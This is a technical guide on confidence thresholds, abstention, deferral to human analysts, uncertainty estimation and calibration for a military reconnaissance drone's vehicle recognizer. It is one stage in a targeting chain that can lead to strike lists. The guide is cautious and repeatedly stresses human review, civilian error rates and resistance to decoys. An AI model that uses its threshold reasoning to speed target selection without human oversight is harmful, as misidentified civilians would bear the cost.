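This version can treat two vehicles with the same score differently. Suppose a false launcher label carries a penalty of 20 when the vehicle is civilian but only 1 when it is another military vehicle. One vehicle has a 90% chance of being a launcher, 9% of being another military vehicle and 1% of being civilian. Labeling it a launcher has an expected penalty of 0.29, less than the 0.5 for deferring, so the drone should apply the label. For a second vehicle, the chances are 90%, 2% and 8%. The same label has an expected penalty of 1.62, so the drone should defer.

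The penalty for abstaining can also vary by case, as it does in the version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). The drone's penalty for deferring might be higher, for example, when the vehicle is about to drive out of view.

### Setting a limit instead of a cost

Few commanders would say how many deferrals they would accept to avoid a strike on a bus. Franc and colleagues note that errors and abstentions are hard to weigh against each other when they are measured in different units. A program can instead cap the selective error rate and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize errors. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies a limit on abstentions for cases where nobody can quantify the harm of an abstention but reviewers can handle only a certain number. When one kind of error is more harmful than the other but the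 amount of harm is unknown, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes limiting the abstention rate in each class.

Franc and colleagues prove that setting a penalty for abstaining, capping errors and requiring a minimum coverage all lead to the same kind of rule, a threshold on the expected loss from answering. A program that caps errors therefore also sets how bad a deferral is relative to an error, even if nobody intended to. If the cap leads to a confidence threshold of 0.90, the program is treating a deferral as a tenth as bad as an error. At 0.97, it is accepting about 33 deferrals to prevent one error. Calculating this ratio is a useful check on a cap that a committee chose because it was a round number.

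### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective error rate at every level of coverage. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes how a developer could use the curve to see whether a 2% error limit is achievable and how much coverage would remain.

For the drone, suppose the scores now sort right labels from wrong ones better than the earlier example requirement demanded. Three points on its curve might be:

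| Threshold | Labels sent | Wrong labels | Coverage | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 32 | 100% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 6 | 75% | 2% |
| 0.97 | 220 | 2 | 55% | 0.9% |

Neither threshold would meet the 80% coverage floor in the earlier requirement, so a program that wanted to use either one would have to lower the floor.

The average error rate understates the risk of error for labels that barely pass the threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, only 2% of all labels sent are wrong, but a label that barely passes has a 10% chance of being wrong.

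A perfect ranking would put all 368 correct labels ahead of the 32 wrong ones, so the drone could reach 92% coverage without an error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the gap between real systems and this ideal to five sources:

- ambiguous inputs
- models too simple for the task
- scores that rank cases in the wrong order
- small samples
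- practical faults such as distribution shift

They also found that simple recalibration does little to close the gap. It raises or lowers the scores but rarely changes their order. If recalibration lowered every score of 0.97 to 0.93 and every 0.90 to 0.82, the 300 highest-scoring vehicles would still be the same 300, with the same 6 errors. Recalibration makes the threshold match the actual probability that a classification is correct, which matters for Chow's rule. To get fewer errors at the same coverage, the developer needs scores based on more information about each image, or several models whose outputs can be checked against one another.

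Requiring that a drone never send a wrong label could prevent it from sending any labels. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied an idealized case in which training labels contain no mistakes and the true rule is among the candidates that the software considers. The software keeps every candidate that fits all the training examples and answers only when they all agree. Since the true rule is one of them, a unanimous answer must be right. If the list of candidates is finite, the software can still answer a guaranteed share of cases, but El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no such guarantee is possible in general for an infinite list. Even when the candidates are straight-line boundaries between classes, some data would force the software to decline every case.

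A small, stated error rate is more realistic. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a method that takes a trained network, a target error rate and a tolerated chance of missing the target. It sorts a set of labeled images by confidence score, then searches for the lowest threshold that meets the target. At each step, it calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the observed errors, and compares that with the target. This matters because in a small sample the true rate could be well above the observed one. Six errors in 300 labels is an observed rate of 2%, but the upper bound on the true rate is just under 4% at 95% confidence.

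The researchers allowed a 0.1% chance of failure and tested the method on images they had kept back. On a collection with ten kinds of object, where the network was about 94% accurate, a 1% error target gave 79% coverage and an actual error rate of 0.92%. Coverage was much lower on harder tasks. With a 2% target, it was 85% for ten kinds of object, 21% for a hundred, and 26% for the thousand in ImageNet, where they used a different network. A buyer who applies an error limit from an easy task to a harder one may end up with a drone that rarely classifies anything.

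The guarantee assumes that images encountered in the field come from the same distribution as the images used to set the threshold. A new type of launcher or a first snowfall breaks that assumption, and the method gives no warning when it does.

### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Chow's rule applies a fixed penalty for abstaining, but in practice the harm from deferring a case depends partly on how likely the person reviewing it is to get it wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) addresses this with a method called learning to defer. The software estimates whether it or the reviewer would do better on each case, and passes on only those where the reviewer would.

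They illustrate this with software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment. Ordinary abstention would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the software should answer even when its confidence is low. Madras and colleagues show that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every input.

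If the reviewer errs on a share $h$ of cases like this one, and a review costs $c$ in time and delay, a deferral costs $h+c$. The software should then answer when

$$p \ge 1-h-c$$

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even thresholds that likewise account for both review cost and human error. When review cost is zero, the condition matches a result that Mozannar and Sontag prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), which is that the software should defer when its chance of being right is no higher than the person's.

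Suppose analysts take 20 seconds to review each vehicle the drone defers, and get 10% of them wrong. At a threshold of 0.90, the drone defers 100 vehicles an hour, which take 33 minutes to review. The analysts make 10 errors and the drone makes 6, for a total of 16. At 0.97, the drone defers 180 vehicles an hour, which take the full 60 minutes to review. The drone's errors fall to 2, but the analysts' errors rise to 18, so the total rises to 20.

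The stricter threshold produces more errors because of the 80 extra vehicles it sends to the analysts. The drone would have mislabeled 4 of them (5%), while the analysts mislabel 8 (10%). This result depends on the assumption that analysts do as badly on these fairly clear vehicles as on the 100 most doubtful ones. If they mislabeled fewer than 5% of the extra 80, the stricter threshold would produce fewer errors.

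| Assumption about analysts | Total errors at 0.90 | Total errors at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| They never err | 6 | 2 |
| They err on 10% of all deferred vehicles | 16 | 20 |
| They err on 10% of the most doubtful 100 and 3% of the other 80 | 16 | About 14 |
| They err on 10% with 33 minutes of work an hour, and on 15% with 60 | 16 | 29 |

Fatigue alone could remove nearly all the benefit of deferral, since the drone makes 32 errors when it classifies every vehicle itself. A program cannot choose between these thresholds until it has measured how accurately its analysts classify both groups of vehicles.

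Software can also learn the classification task and the deferral rule together, so that it concentrates on the cases people find hard. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on small photographs, with reviewers simulated from real people's answers. The reviewers alone were right 95.2% of the time. Joint training raised that to 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for a method that trained the two parts separately and compared their confidence. However, the jointly trained system deferred 48% of the images, while the other deferred only 21%. For a headquarters short of analysts, that extra work could outweigh a gain of about one percentage point.

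According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the earlier penalties used in this kind of training lack realizable consistency. This means that training may fail to find a combination of classifier and deferral rule that makes no errors, even when one is available.

Deferral can also concentrate errors on one group. In another simulation, Mozannar and Sontag used software to screen tweets for offensive language. The software alone had a false alarm rate 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets, while the simulated reviewer alone had a gap of 3 points. When the software deferred by comparing confidence, the combined system's gap was 45 points. A program should therefore count the combined system's final errors on civilian vehicles separately, because the software and the operator can each perform acceptably alone but not together.

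### Reviewer capacity

An analyst with exactly 60 minutes of work in each hour will fall behind, because vehicles arrive in bunches and the analyst cannot recover the idle time between them. If deferrals arrive at random at 100 an hour, an image waits about 12.5 seconds on average before review, but at 180 an hour the queue keeps growing.

In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) look for the two thresholds that make the best use of a fixed amount of human review. For a yes-or-no question where both kinds of error are equally serious, the most valuable cases to review are those with a probability closest to 50%. Reviewing a case at 50% prevents an error half the time, while reviewing one at 95% prevents an error only 5% of the time. Once the most uncertain cases have been reviewed, each additional review therefore tends to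 bring less benefit. Their simulations also show that lowering the bottom threshold finds more positive cases, because people then review cases that the software would have dismissed. For the drone, that would mean finding more launchers. Raising the top threshold doesn't find more launchers, but it reduces false launcher labels.

These calculations assume that reviewers never err, as in the first row of the table above. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models the reviewer's accuracy as changing with accumulated workload, and sets upper and lower limits on that workload. For teams, *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) proposes software that learns which reviewers are good at which cases while keeping each reviewer's workload within their long-run capacity.

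The threshold can also depend on the length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that pass doubtful questions to experts. It proves that the best threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the full penalty for one more deferral to the penalty for an error. The full penalty includes the delay that the new case causes for others, so the threshold falls as the queue grows.

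For the drone, suppose an error carries a penalty of 1, a review carries a penalty of 0.02, and each waiting image adds 0.005 for every nine seconds it waits. If no later images joined the queue, the formula would give a threshold of about 0.97 with an empty queue and 0.90 with seven images waiting. In the paper's experiment with medical questions, taking the queue into account helped when experts could not keep up and otherwise made no difference.

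A military program would need to change two features of this approach before using it. First, the model requires software to answer whenever the queue is full, however doubtful the answer is. That might be tolerable in customer support, one of the uses the researchers mention, but the drone should withhold the doubtful label, store the image and report "not assessed". Second, the threshold falls as the queue fills, so an opponent could use a column of ambiguous decoys to make the drone send more doubtful labels without review. The specification should therefore set a score below which the drone never sends a label, whatever the backlog.

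Saketos and colleagues also point out that the system learns the right answer only for cases it defers. If the drone is overconfident about one kind of truck, it will keep sending those labels without an analyst seeing and correcting them. Their algorithm therefore assumes the worst about the software's accuracy until reviews show otherwise. A simpler safeguard would be to send analysts a random sample of accepted labels. Reviewing ten an hour would take just over three minutes and, at a 2% error rate, would turn up an error about every five hours.

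### Unknown vehicles, coarser labels and second looks

Chow's rule covers doubt among the listed classes, so it does not detect a vehicle that belongs to none of them. The drone needs a separate measure of unfamiliarity, with its own threshold and message, because unfamiliar and blurred vehicles need different remedies. If the drone checks for unfamiliarity first, a high softmax score cannot override the result.

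A broader label can be more useful than none when the exact class is doubtful but the broader one is not. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) arranges classes in a tree and counts a label as correct if it names the exact class or any broader class above it. The drone could add up the probabilities within each branch and report the narrowest label that passes the threshold. If it assigns 55% to launcher, 42% to other military vehicle and 3% to civilian vehicle, "launcher" falls short of a 90% threshold, so the drone would report "military vehicle, type unclear", which has a combined probability of 97%.

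The broadest answer, "vehicle, type unclear", is nearly always right but gives very little information. If it counted toward coverage, a developer could meet any coverage floor with a system that gave that answer every time. The requirement should count coarse labels separately and state what headquarters may do with them. "Military vehicle, type unclear" should not be enough to put a vehicle on a list of launchers to strike.

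A second look is worth taking when the errors or deferrals it should prevent cost more than the look itself. Suppose an error costs 1, a deferral costs 0.15 and a closer pass costs 0.03. A vehicle has a 70% chance of being a launcher, so labeling it now would cost 0.30 on average, and deferring is cheaper. Suppose a closer pass has a 60% chance of raising the probability to 95%. Otherwise the probability falls to about 33%, and the drone defers. The expected cost of looking again is

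$$0.03 + (0.6 \times 0.05) + (0.4 \times 0.15) = 0.12$$

That is less than 0.15, so the drone should make the pass. If haze would spoil the new picture as well, the pass would add 0.03 and change nothing. The calculation also leaves out the risk that the drone gets shot down on the way, which the program would have to add to the 0.03.

If the drone judges each picture separately and stops as soon as one score clears the threshold, each extra picture adds another chance of accepting a wrong label. If that chance is 2% per picture, it rises to almost 10% over five independent pictures. The software should instead combine all the pictures into one score, without counting five frames from the same angle as five separate pieces of evidence. A reasonable rule would allow one or two more looks before requiring the software to defer.

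### Tests on military imagery

Most published tests of rejection in military recognition measure whether software can spot a type of target missing from its training. In *An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images*, Scherreik and Rigling (2015) used infrared pictures of wheeled vehicles, armored personnel carriers and tanks, leaving one or more classes out of training. They separately assessed how well the software told the known classes apart and how well its threshold worked. Testers of the drone could do the same by leaving out one launcher type at a time.

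*Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images with a rejection option* (2023) builds on Openmax, a method that lets a neural network reject unknown classes. In *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, Warner and Patel (2024) compared Openmax with two methods based on yes-or-no classifiers, using a model that classifies ships in satellite pictures. Both methods identified unknown images better than Openmax did. Warner and Patel present detecting unknown images as a way for an operator to know whether to believe a label.

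Sonar images are noisy because echoes arrive by several paths and plants and animals cause interference. *Decision Support with Belief Functions Theory for Seabed Characterization* (2008) describes seabed-mapping software that can reject an outlier or list several possible seabed types when it cannot choose one. Published tests of rejection or deferral appear to be scarce for mine hunting, where mistaking a mine for a harmless object could sink a ship.

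These studies concentrate on the software, but a deferral requirement also needs evidence about the people who receive the rejected images. Civilian research offers limited help because Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers, and Mozannar and Sontag simulated their reviewers. A program will have to measure its own analysts' error rate on deferred images at the planned workload.

*READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents in business, evaluates human review as part of the system, then chooses the cheapest arrangement that meets a reliability target. A similar requirement for the drone might read: "On the agreed test set, at 400 detections an hour and with one trained analyst reviewing deferred images, at most 4% of vehicles shall have a wrong final label, and no deferred image shall wait more than 60 seconds for review." If analysts err on 10% of deferred vehicles, the 0.90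 threshold just meets the error limit, with 16 wrong labels in 400. The 0.97 threshold fails with 20, although it would have appeared safer in a test of the drone alone.

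## Choosing an uncertainty method that fits the hardware

A threshold works only if the score it is applied to is informative, and better scores usually take more computation. The drone's camera records 30 frames a second, which gives its processor about 33 milliseconds for each. If one pass of an image through the recognizer takes 20 milliseconds, about 13 remain for everything else, including any uncertainty estimate.

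The requirement writer needs to know roughly how much computation each method needs. Otherwise the specification may require better uncertainty scores than the drone's processor can compute in time.

### Softmax and temperature scaling

The softmax score is free, because the recognizer computes it anyway, but it is often too high.

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues tested on neural networks in 2017, corrects scores that are generally too high or too low. The software divides every raw score by one number, the temperature $T$, before applying softmax:

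$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

To find $T$, the developer runs the finished network on labeled images kept out of training and picks the value that gives the lowest average penalty. For the vehicle with raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 lowers the launcher's share from 84% to 63%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. In *UAT-LITE* (2026), a network with temperature scaling ran about as fast as one without it.

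*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), describes temperature scaling as a strong baseline that adds almost no computation. But it improves calibration only on images like those used to set it. The software applies the same correction to a clear image of a truck and to an image of a launcher type absent from its training data, so the correction gives no warning that the launcher is unfamiliar.

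### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Another approach is to get several answers for the same image and measure how much they differ. Monte Carlo dropout does this with a single network. Developers train many networks with dropout, which switches off a random set of internal units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on during use. The software runs the same image through the network perhaps 30 times, with different units off each time. The average output is the prediction, and a wider spread indicates greater uncertainty.

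More passes give a steadier estimate, but *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found diminishing returns beyond 20 to 30. All the passes use variations of one trained network, so they tend to produce overly similar results for images far from the training data. The reported uncertainty also depends on the dropout rate, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, averages the outputs of several networks, commonly five, trained on the same task from different random starting points. The networks tend to learn different solutions, so their outputs may be similar for familiar vehicles but differ for unfamiliar ones.

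That disagreement is useful because it can separate blurred vehicles from unfamiliar ones, which need different remedies. The usual measure compares the entropy of the average prediction with the average entropy of the members' own predictions:

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here $M$ is the number of members, $p_m$ is member $m$'s prediction and $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction. Entropy, $H$, is 0 bits when the prediction is certain and 1 bit when it is evenly split between two classes. Suppose four networks estimate the probability that a vehicle is a launcher. For a blurred vehicle, all four give 50%. For an unfamiliar one, two give 99% and two give 1%. The average is 50% in both cases, with an entropy of 1 bit, but the disagreement is 0 bits for the blurred vehicle and 0.92 bits for the unfamiliar one.

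The measure is not perfect. Gillis and Trappenberg cite research showing that it can understate missing knowledge when there are more than two classes.

Comparisons published in 2019 and 2020 found that deep ensembles outperformed dropout and other approximate Bayesian methods, and researchers came to treat them as the gold standard. Later work has found a smaller advantage. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the advantage shrinks once each member is well calibrated, and methods that need less computation can provide much of the same benefit. They recommend comparing methods that use equal amounts of computation. For the drone, that means testing five small networks against one larger network that takes the same total time to run.

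Some ensembles designed to save memory and compute behave almost like a single model. BatchEnsemble stores one shared set of weights plus a small adjustment for each member. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that its members almost never disagreed, even about unfamiliar images. A buyer who is offered an ensemble should ask how often its members disagree about vehicles missing from the training data.

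### Methods that need one pass

An ordinary network may represent an unfamiliar launcher internally in almost the same way as a familiar truck. Distance-aware methods try to prevent this, and the best known is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It constrains the network's layers during training so that images far from the training data stay far from it in the internal representation. The last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from known examples. The software uses that uncertainty to shrink the raw scores, which pulls the class shares closer together.

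Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP among the strongest single-network methods, with results close to an ensemble's. They caution that these methods' estimates are sensitive to the network's design and training. Training can also require much more time and memory. In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026), a related method called DUQ took 248 seconds for each round of training, compared with 36 for a plain network, and used more than twice the memory. Once trained, it ran as fast as the plain network.

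Last-layer Bayesian methods replace each fixed weight in the network's final layer with a range of plausible values. One version, the Laplace approximation, measures how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move from their trained values. If the loss hardly rises, many values fit the data and the range is wide. The developer can add the Laplace approximation to a trained network without retraining it.

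However, last-layer Laplace keeps everything before the last layer fixed. If the earlier layers confuse a new launcher with a truck, the last layer cannot separate them. Gillis and Trappenberg rate the method as similar to or worse than plain softmax at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

An evidential network reports an amount of evidence for each class. The software adds 1 to each amount, then divides each by the new total to get probabilities. Evidence of 15, 1 and 1 gives the leading class 80%, and so does evidence of 159, 19 and 19, but the lower total in the first case shows that much less evidence supports the score.

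*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* reports that a basic evidential network and a plain one both took 52 seconds to run. Basic evidential networks can still be overconfident about images very different from the training data. Some variants correct this by also estimating how common similar images were in training. One of these took 96 seconds and another took 264. Other variants train on examples of unfamiliar objects, which works only if those examples resemble what the drone later encounters.

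### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single label, and it can use the scores from any of the methods above. Suppose a developer wants the set to contain the true class at least 90% of the time and has 19 labeled vehicles held out from training.

1. For each of the 19, the developer subtracts the probability that the recognizer gave the true class from 1. A result near 1 means the recognizer did badly.
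2. The developer sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the 18th, because 90% of 19 + 1 is 18. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For each new vehicle, the software lists every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70, or 0.30.

A vehicle with shares of 84%, 11% and 4% gets a set containing only "launcher". One with shares of 50%, 42% and 8% gets a set containing "launcher" and "other military vehicle", which the drone could treat as an abstention.

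The method guarantees that the set for a new vehicle contains its true class with a probability of at least 90%. This holds for any recognizer, although a poor one will produce large sets. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the 19 calibration vehicles and the new one would not change the probabilities. A new type of launcher breaks this assumption, and so does a calibration set made of 19 frames of the same truck.

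The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new vehicles. With 19 calibration vehicles, the long-run rate for any one set typically differs from 90% by six or seven percentage points. With 999, the difference is about one point.

The 90% guarantee is also an average over all classes. If 40 of the drone's 400 vehicles are launchers, the sets could omit the true class for all 40, include it for the other 360, and still reach 90%. Calibrating each class separately fixes this, but requires at least 9 launcher examples for a 90% guarantee and at least 99 for a 99% guarantee.

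The guarantee also does not limit the error rate among single labels. Suppose 200 of the 400 sets list all three classes, so they cannot be wrong. The other 200 could each name one class, and 40 of them could be wrong, a selective error rate of 20%. A program that needs to limit this rate should use a method that controls it directly, such as Geifman and El-Yaniv's.

### The timing budget

The table assumes that one pass takes 20 milliseconds and that repeated passes run in turn.

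| Method | Time per frame | Memory | Extra data or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 20 ms | One network | None |
| Temperature scaling | 20 ms | One network | Labeled images kept out of training |
| Dropout, 30 passes | 600 ms | One network | None if the network trained with dropout |
| Ensemble, 5 members | 100 ms | Five networks | Four more training runs |
| SNGP | Slightly over 20 ms | Slightly over one network | Retraining |
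| Last-layer Laplace | Slightly over 20 ms | Slightly over one network | Access to training data, no retraining |
| Basic evidential network | About 20 ms | One network | Retraining |
| Conformal prediction | 20 ms | One network | Labeled images that match conditions in use |

The ensemble could process every third frame and the dropout network every eighteenth. Running the passes in parallel saves time if the processor has idle capacity. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025) suggests copying the image and processing all the copies as one batch. In *GroupEnsemble*, Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) timed this for part of an object detector on a workstation graphics card. One pass took 10.7 milliseconds, five dropout passes in a batch took 18.4, and five ensemble members run one after another took 53.4.

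Small processors have less spare capacity. *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a drone that carries a Jetson Orin NX, a compact computer for robots. Running several copies of the drone's network in parallel produced pose estimates more often, but the copies competed for the processor and each estimate was older when it arrived. The Jetson's speed also varied with air temperature, so a program should test timing in hot conditions.

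Frame rate and delay need separate limits. The fruit-counting system in *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) handles more than 30 frames a second even though each frame takes longer than 33 milliseconds to process, because different stages work on different frames at the same time. The delay is harmless when counting fruit but could matter when a weapon is tracking a moving vehicle.

The surveillance drone doesn't need a careful estimate for every frame, since it sends a label only every nine seconds on average. After the ordinary pass it has 13 milliseconds free per frame, or about 400 milliseconds per second. Thirty dropout passes would use the spare time from a second and a half of video, so the drone could check every label and still keep up. The real margin may be smaller, because tracking objects between frames took another 15 to 19 milliseconds in the fruit-counting system.

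If there is less time, the drone can run the slower method only on doubtful vehicles, but it needs a reliable rule for choosing them. If it checks only labels with low softmax scores, it will skip an unfamiliar launcher labeled "civilian vehicle, 97%". It would be safer to check every launcher label, every low score and every vehicle that a one-pass distance measure flags as unusual.

A developer can also distill an ensemble by training one network to reproduce its outputs. The drone then stores and runs only that network, though the developer still has to train the ensemble first. The new network has to learn how much the ensemble's members disagree as well as their average. If it learns only the average, it will give 50% for both the blurred and the unfamiliar vehicle in the earlier example.

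Sampling only the last layer is faster still. If that layer takes 0.1 milliseconds of the 20, thirty samples bring the total to about 23 milliseconds. The weakness, shared by all last-layer methods, is that the earlier layers stay fixed.

### Measurements on small processors

Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass*, timed ResNet-18, a common image network, on an ARM Cortex-A76 processor. One pass through the ordinary network took 13 milliseconds. Thirty samples from a Bayesian version, in which every weight has a range of values, took 14.7 seconds. Their method, which carries an average and a variance through the network in a single pass, took 158 milliseconds.

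The comparison probably overstates how long sampling takes, since thirty passes of the plain network at 13 milliseconds each would take only 0.4 seconds. Speed depends heavily on both the software and the chip. Tuning the plain network for the processor cut its time from 490 milliseconds to 13. On an older Cortex-A53, even the tuned network took 134 milliseconds, which is too slow for 30 frames a second with no uncertainty estimate added.

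Klein and colleagues also tried making only the last layer probabilistic, which made their method up to 28 times faster. On a fairly easy collection of images, this faster version detected unfamiliar pictures almost as well as the full version. On a harder one, its accuracy was 38%, compared with 64% for the full version. A developer who proposes this shortcut should show that it works on images from the drone.

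Programmable chips, whose circuits a developer can configure for one task, do better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm and Hardware Co-Design for Efficient Complex-Valued Uncertainty Estimation*, ran dropout on patches of radar imagery on such a chip. Three passes took 0.70 milliseconds with a small network and 3.64 milliseconds with a larger one, using under 5 watts. A 112-watt graphics card took 9.65 and 16.73 milliseconds. But three passes are few, and at the same rate thirty passes of the larger network would take about 36 milliseconds, just over the drone's limit.

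In their search for the best places to put dropout, the most accurate design on one set of radar images had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 7.4 percentage points. Another design had a gap of 1.3 points and was only about half a point less accurate. A developer whose contract rewards accuracy alone would pick the worse-calibrated design.

The resources needed to estimate uncertainty varied widely between two studies that used the more powerful Jetson Orin AGX. In *UfM* (2026), which estimates distances from images, estimating uncertainty with a ten-member ensemble took about 90% of the time, energy and memory. In *Aleatoric Uncertainty from AI-based 6D Object Pose Predictors for Object-relative State Estimation* (2025), extra outputs that predict the noise in each measurement added 0.6% to processing time. Those outputs capture only uncertainty from ambiguous data, so they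 would not show that a launcher was unfamiliar to the model.

Computing and checking false alarms both use energy that a drone needs for flight. Enciso, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ, Write-Free FeFET GRNG*, consider search-and-rescue drones that descend to check each detection. On conventional hardware, they put a Bayesian network's energy use per operation at 6.2 times that of an ordinary network, for each sampling pass. They designed an experimental chip to reduce this. Before rejecting a method because it uses too much energy, a program should subtract the energy saved by avoiding unnecessary checks from the energy used for computing.

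The smallest devices, microcontrollers with kilobytes of memory, often cannot hold an ensemble. *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for these devices that compares each prediction with recent ones and raises its uncertainty estimate when labels flip, scores shift or the internal representation changes abruptly. The monitor is typically 50 to 60% smaller and 30 to 45% faster than the ensembles in the paper's comparison.

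Consistency over time can mislead because a frozen camera produces perfectly consistent predictions, so this monitor would need a separate check for repeated frames. Because it sets its abstention threshold from its own recent scores, without labels, it can control how often the device abstains but cannot guarantee an error rate.

### What compression does to confidence

Developers often compress a network to fit it onto a small processor. The usual technique, quantization, stores numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 or 32. Even if accuracy falls only slightly, the confidence scores may no longer be reliable.

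Quantization slightly shifts each raw score. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) proves that the top two classes swap places when the runner-up gains more on the leader than the original gap between them. If a vehicle's top two scores are 4 and 2, its label changes only when the relative shift exceeds 2, but if they are 2.1 and 2.0, a shift of just over 0.1 is enough. Labels with close scores are therefore the easiest to reverse, and these are also the cases that an abstention threshold has to sort. Temperature scaling cannot undo a reversal because it never changes the order of the classes.

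Most measurements come from language models, and the results are mixed. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), reducing a small model's precision from 16 bits to 4 raised its average gap between confidence and accuracy from 18 percentage points to 33. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that average confidence usually changed little. Stable confidence can still mislead if accuracy falls, as it did in *Bits or permutations?*. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier studies, which found that the effects were largest where the original model was already unsure and that developers can recalibrate a model after compressing it.

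The closest evidence for an image recognizer comes from *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025), which tested models that link images with text. Compression to 8 bits often improved calibration in models trained on carefully selected data and worsened it in models trained on noisy web data. Compressing only the image part generally did less harm than compressing the text part. Published tests of ordinary image recognizers appear scarce, so a program has to test its own recognizer.

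The developer should compress the model before calibrating. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set its thresholds separately at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and the error rate stayed under the 10% limit each time. The share of questions answered was more sensitive to compression. A compressed recognizer could likewise meet the drone's error limit but fall below its coverage floor.

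The Department of Defense manual for operational testing says evaluators will consider the effects of compression or conversion when a model moves between platforms. A contract can be more specific: "The developer shall set the temperature and all thresholds using the compressed recognizer on the processor that the drone will carry, and shall repeat this after any change to either."

### Where to start

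Temperature scaling on a plain network is the baseline for any program. A developer who proposes a method that needs more computation should show that it leaves fewer errors at the same coverage, or catches unfamiliar vehicles that the baseline misses. The table lists suggestions for which method to try next.

| Hardware | Data and training available | Main doubt | Method to try |
|---|---|---|---|
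| Microcontroller | Labeled examples of normal and degraded images | Sudden changes in image quality | Monitor that compares successive frames |
| Embedded processor, almost full | Training data, but no chance to retrain | Overconfidence on familiar types | Last-layer Laplace |
| Embedded processor, almost full | Training data and time to retrain | Unfamiliar vehicles | SNGP or another distance-aware method |
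| Embedded processor with time between labels | Network trained with dropout | Blurred and unfamiliar vehicles | 20 to 30 dropout passes on selected vehicles |
| Programmable chip | Time to design circuits for one network | Blurred and unfamiliar vehicles | Dropout built into the chip |
| Ground station with a graphics card | Time and data to train five networks | Blurred and unfamiliar vehicles | Deep ensemble |
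| Any of these | Labeled images of each class from the conditions of use | Which classes remain possible | Conformal prediction, calibrated by class |

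## Checking that confidence scores are calibrated

Testers have to check the drone's scores against vehicles whose class they already know, whichever method produces the scores. They cannot check one score by itself, because even when the scores are well calibrated, one in ten labels with a score of 0.90 will be wrong.

### The definition and the usual measures

Let $S$ be the score that the recognizer attaches to a label, and let $Y$ be 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The recognizer is perfectly calibrated if, for every score $s$ that it gives,

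$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s) = s$$

No real recognizer is perfectly calibrated. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, define approximate calibration using two numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$. The score must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true share of correct labels in at least $1-\alpha$ of cases. If a program set both numbers at 5%, up to one label in 20 could have a score off by more than 5 percentage points.

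To estimate the gap, testers sort the labels into bands by score. They then compare the average score in each band with the share of labels that were correct. The drone's 400 labels might give these results:

| Score band | Labels | Average score | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.90 | 100 | 82% | 74 (74%) | 8 points too high |
| 0.90 to 0.97 | 80 | 94% | 76 (95%) | 1 point too low |
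| 0.97 and above | 220 | 99% | 218 (99.1%) | 0.1 points too low |

A reliability diagram plots the same figures, with the average score along the bottom and the share correct up the side. Perfect calibration would appear as a diagonal line. Here the lowest score band lies 8 points below the line, so the recognizer is overconfident about its lowest-scoring labels.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of labels in each band:

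$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert$$

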